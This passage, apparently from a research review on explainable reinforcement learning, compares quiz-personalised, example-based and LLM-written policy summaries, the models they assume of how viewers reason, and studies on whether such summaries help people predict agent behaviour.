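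A trial with 30 university students then tested whether personalised examples help. All the students learned one policy from the same six examples and took three quizzes. They were then told that a software update might have changed the robot's behaviour, and saw six more examples with two more quizzes in between. For 15 of the students, PPS chose these new examples based on their answers. The other 15 also answered questions, but their answers did not affect which examples they saw.

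The final test had two kinds of question. In task-level questions, students ranked the robot's objectives and removed false ones. The PPS group scored 86% on these in navigation, against 71% for the baseline group, and 88% against 77% in the rescue task. Qian and colleagues call the improvement significant but give no test statistic. In action-level questions, students said what the robot would do in a given state, or what a human teammate should do. The PPS group also did better on these in both tasks, but Qian and colleagues show those scores only in a chart and don't call the difference significant.

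The better-documented gain is therefore in knowing what the robot is for, but a summary is meant to help people predict what it will do. Personalisation also may not have caused the gain, because PPS might choose better examples for everyone. A third group shown examples chosen for somebody else would have tested this.

Quizzing also takes time and can annoy people. The students rated the examples 6.2 out of 7 for importance and the questions 5.3, and about half would have spent three quarters of their time on examples. Lee and colleagues (2024) also tried a version of their lessons that kept the tests and corrections but left out the extra demonstrations after a mistake. This version did not significantly reduce the reward people lost through wrong answers, compared with demonstrations alone. In the harder of the two tasks, people found it less usable than having no tests. Several said they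 wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

### What the quizzes leave assumed

PPS learns what a viewer believes, but it assumes that they have a set of complete policies in mind and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of every policy after a single example. In both of its test domains, the policies correspond to different goals or priorities, so this viewer is close to one who infers rewards. After seeing the robot pass one door, they revise their predictions for the whole room.

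An imitating viewer revises only their predictions for similar states. No fixed candidate describes this viewer, because the policy they imagine changes with every example. PPS would match their answers to the closest candidate and then model their learning from the next example as Bayesian. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold and call for comparisons with other user models.

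Modeling beliefs about rewards instead of policies still requires assuming that the viewer infers. PPS works with policies, whereas Lee and colleagues estimate beliefs about reward weights, and the Bayesian method in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* also works with rewards.

Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, came closer to identifying kinds of viewer. Their robot explains its actions to supervisors of several types, and infers a supervisor's type from which actions that supervisor finds unexpected. It can also hold back an explanation to see whether the supervisor needs it. In a study with 40 people, the comparison robot gave explanations meant to satisfy every type at once, much like a single summary for all viewers. People with the personalised robot finished faster (101 seconds against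 120), found fewer of its actions unexpected at the end (0.65 against 1.45), and scored higher on a quiz about the task (3.45 out of 4 against 2.6). All three differences were significant (p-values between 0.02 and 0.04).

However, these types differed in their beliefs about the task. One, for example, thought refuelling was unnecessary. The researchers also created the types by giving each participant a particular set of false facts. The same approach could treat ways of reasoning as the hidden type, but these are unlikely to be so clear-cut.

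### A question that reveals how the viewer reasons

In the corridor, asking what the agent does in cell 6 is enough to tell three viewers apart. After seeing *right in cell 3* and *stay in cell 4*, the reward-inferring viewer expects *left*, an imitating viewer who goes by nearness expects *stay*, and one who goes by colour expects *right*. Asking about cell 2 would not tell them apart, because all three would answer *right*.

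To find such questions, a program could use the entropy rule from PPS with viewer models in place of candidate policies. For each model *M* it would compute the reconstruction $\hat{\pi}(T, M)$ from the summary *T* that the viewer has seen. It would then ask about the state where the answer should leave the least uncertainty about *M*:

$$s_q = \arg\min_{s \notin T}\; H(M \mid a;\, s, T).$$

Suppose the three viewers are equally common, and people give the answer their model predicts 80% of the time and each of the other two answers 10% of the time. There is then an 80% probability that someone who answers *left* in cell 6 is inferring a reward. If they also answer *left* in cell 7, the probability rises to 97%. The program can use this person's probabilities, instead of those for viewers in general, in the average objective for a joint summary.

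The question works only if the summary has already ruled out other goals. If the viewer has seen only *right in cell 1*, an answer of *right* in cell 6 could come from a viewer who copies or from one who thinks the agent is heading for the far wall. The program couldn't tell whether the viewer reasons differently or believes the agent has a different goal. It should therefore first show examples that would lead reward-inferring viewers to mostly agree on the goal.

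Larger domains have plenty of suitable questions. Given the reward summary of the grid, one of the two viewers that Lage and colleagues simulated got all nine test states right and the other got only one, so the two must have disagreed on at least eight. Comparing each participant's nine answers with the two sets of predictions might have helped classify the people whose written accounts were too vague.

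Real answers would be noisier than those in the corridor example, since people often matched neither model. Suppose there are four actions, as in the HIV simulator, and a person gives the answer predicted by the better-fitting model half the time and each of the others one time in six. Starting from even odds, a program would need about eight questions on average to be 95% sure which of two models fits better, even if the models disagreed on every question. This is manageable, since students in the PPS trial answered 18 quiz questions per task, but it is a lot to ask for a summary with a dozen examples.

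Zhu and colleagues describe a similar idea in their overview of machine teaching. A teacher who doesn't know how strongly a learner pulls slopes towards zero can ask the learner for a prediction and use the answer to update an estimate of that strength. They suggest mixing such questions with the teaching and using active learning to choose them.

Psychologists already have methods for choosing questions that separate theories of how people learn. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) examined an experiment that Medin and Schaffer had designed by intuition to test exemplar theory. By computing how much each possible experiment should reveal, the study found one that needed only a third as many participants. Aushev, Clarte and colleagues (2023), in *Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection*, extended the approach to models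 that can simulate answers but can't give their exact probabilities. In simulated experiments, their method was up to 100 times faster than comparable ones. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) adds questions one at a time until the next would reveal almost nothing, which would also be a sensible point to end a quiz.

Nobody appears to have used such questions to choose a policy summary. Some systems may already collect relevant evidence but discard it. For example, Lee and colleagues' program resets its estimate of a person's beliefs when new answers conflict heavily with it. Such a conflict could mean the person has changed their mind or was not paying attention, but it could also mean they are not inferring a reward at all.

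Asking people directly how they reason is simpler but less dependable. Qian and colleagues rejected direct questions about beliefs because people often can't put their expectations into words, and what they do say is hard to turn into probabilities. When Narayan required explanations, two coders agreed on the type of reasoning in 78% of the cases they both read, though some participants wrote only a few words or nonsense. The requirement did not significantly change how taxing participants found the learning. A question about reasons might also prompt people to look for a goal they otherwise wouldn't have considered, whereas a prediction question gives no such hint.

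Whichever question the program asks, it would have to keep checking, because people may change how they reason as they learn more about a task.

### Letting a language model write the summary

A written summary avoids some of these difficulties because the writer can state the agent's goal outright. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, a system that uses a large language model to write the summary. SySLLM runs the agent for multiple episodes and turns each observation and action into a short sentence, such as "move forward". It gives the model this record, the rewards, a description of the task and instructions for a concise summary. If the record is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises those summaries.

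Because a language model's output varies, SySLLM generates several versions of the summary and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It keeps a version at a moderate distance from the average, so that it is neither too generic nor too unusual.

Admoni and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to apply the method to nine agents. Seven acted in small grid worlds and two in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The summaries mix goals with rules. One agent "consistently turns towards the nearest key or door", while another, which sees only its immediate surroundings, "follows a right-wall method". For an agent that acted at random, GPT-4 Turbo described the behaviour as unstructured, without attributing a purpose to it.

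To check the model's summaries, expert graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries under the same instructions. Admoni and colleagues split all the summaries into individual claims and gave half credit for partial matches. The model's summaries covered 84% of the experts' claims, and the experts supported 84% of the model's claims. All the experts rejected the claim that one agent frequently checks for walls.

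These scores are good, but they measure agreement with people who had watched a short video. If the experts and the model both missed something the agent does in rare situations, the scores would not show it.

### Preference and prediction

Admoni and colleagues then compared the written summaries with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar clips. The 192 participants saw both kinds of summary for an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door. They rated the text higher on all eight measures, including clarity and usefulness, and 75.5% preferred it. Several liked that it included reasons for the agent's actions. One participant called the text objective, whereas interpreting the video was "based on my view which is subjective", but the text was also an interpretation, made by the language model instead of the viewer.

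In the second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to pick which of three 20-second videos showed the agent it described. Both groups did better than chance, with no significant difference between them for any of the three agents. An earlier version of the paper, *From Actions to Words* (2025), gives the p-values as 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39. Participants did slightly better with one kind of summary for two agents and with the other kind for the third. For the short-sighted agent, those who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

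Recognising an agent in a video is also easier than predicting its next move, because the video shows all its actions. The 75.5% measures what people like. Participants never predicted actions in new states, so the study can't show whether text improves reconstruction accuracy.

Other studies also suggest that preference is a poor guide to understanding. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people who saw a new kind of summary of how a team of robots divides its work answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly, while those who saw a flowchart-style graph answered 3.1. Yet their ratings showed little preference for the new summaries. In the 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, the full lessons improved people's predictions but not their ratings of their own understanding.

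### From a sentence to an action

The sentence "It goes to the blue cell and stays there" describes the corridor agent's whole policy, and a reader who knows the corridor can use it to work out the right action in all seven cells. In a harder domain, people can be told the objective and still miss about half the questions. In the first PPS study with people, Qian and colleagues told 33 participants the navigation robot's objective, "The robot will go to the closest door but avoid door 4", and the participants then answered an average of 5.97 of 12 questions correctly. They averaged 9.09 of 12 in the rescue task, where they learned the order of the robot's tasks. Guessing among five actions would give 2.4.

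From the sentence about doors, the reader still has to work out which door is closest, how to get around the furniture and how to turn the robot so that it enters facing forwards. The sentence also doesn't mention that the robot always moves forward first when it needs both to move forward and to turn. The rescue robot also had a fixed preference between directions, but people could at least tell from its order of tasks where it would go next.

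Qian and colleagues conclude that a text description of the objective is not enough. Their evidence supports this for a one-sentence description of a goal, but a better description might do more. No group saw examples instead of text, and some participants may not have been paying attention. The program also chose questions on which its candidate policies disagreed, and these questions may have been harder than most.

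A writer can reduce the need for planning by stating a rule instead of a goal. For the corridor, the rule would be to go right if blue is to the right, go left if it is to the left, and stay on blue. The reader then only has to recognise which case applies, much as an imitating viewer recognises a similar state. A goal suits a reader who can plan, so choosing between them still requires an assumption about the viewer. This assumption is easier to avoid, because a writer can include both the goal and the rule in two sentences, whereas serving both viewers with examples can use up the whole summary.

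Some evidence suggests that rules help with prediction. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, approximated an agent's policy with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. They then had a language model explain the agent's action in a given state using the tests that led to it. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's next action more accurately.

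Zhang and colleagues also had a language model predict the actions itself, from either the tests or a sample of the agent's past states and actions. The model did better with the tests in five of six comparisons. The biggest difference was for a search-and-rescue robot in situations that two strategies could explain, where accuracy was 90% with the tests and 5% with the examples. In the sixth comparison, accuracy was 40% with the tests and 75% with the examples. But each of these explanations covers a single decision, and a summary has to help with states that nobody has explained.

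A description in words also depends on the reader seeing the same features as the writer. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired people in a game where a learner collected objects whose value depended on shape and colour. A teacher helped either by sending messages or by playing a round while the learner watched. When teachers could see the shapes and colours, learners scored about the same with messages (100 points) as with demonstrations (98). When teachers could see only the objects' values, learners scored 59 with messages, the same as people with no teacher, and 105 with demonstrations.

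When both players saw the same things, messages did convey more precise ideas than demonstrations, such as that pink circles in particular were valuable. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of any colour. In a study with artificial agents, *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), demonstrations likewise worked better for easy tasks and language for harder ones.

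In the HIV simulator, a sentence about a blood measurement would help only viewers who could find that measurement on the chart. Viewers who compare the shapes of whole charts, as some participants did, might learn more from an example. SySLLM has a similar weakness because its summary can mention only what the program's captions describe.

A fluent description can also be wrong or leave out a fault. If the corridor agent turned left in cell 2, "it goes to the blue cell" would still be true from five of the seven cells, and a reader would have no reason to expect the agent to fail from the other two. SySLLM gives the language model a description of the task, so the model could say that an agent pursues the intended goal when it only partly does. Zhang and colleagues found that non-experts struggle to spot made-up facts in such explanations.

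Admoni and colleagues suggest showing examples of each pattern the text describes. A viewer could then check the claims against the agent's real behaviour, and a viewer who prefers to copy would have examples to copy. But choosing those examples raises the same question about how the reader of the text generalises.
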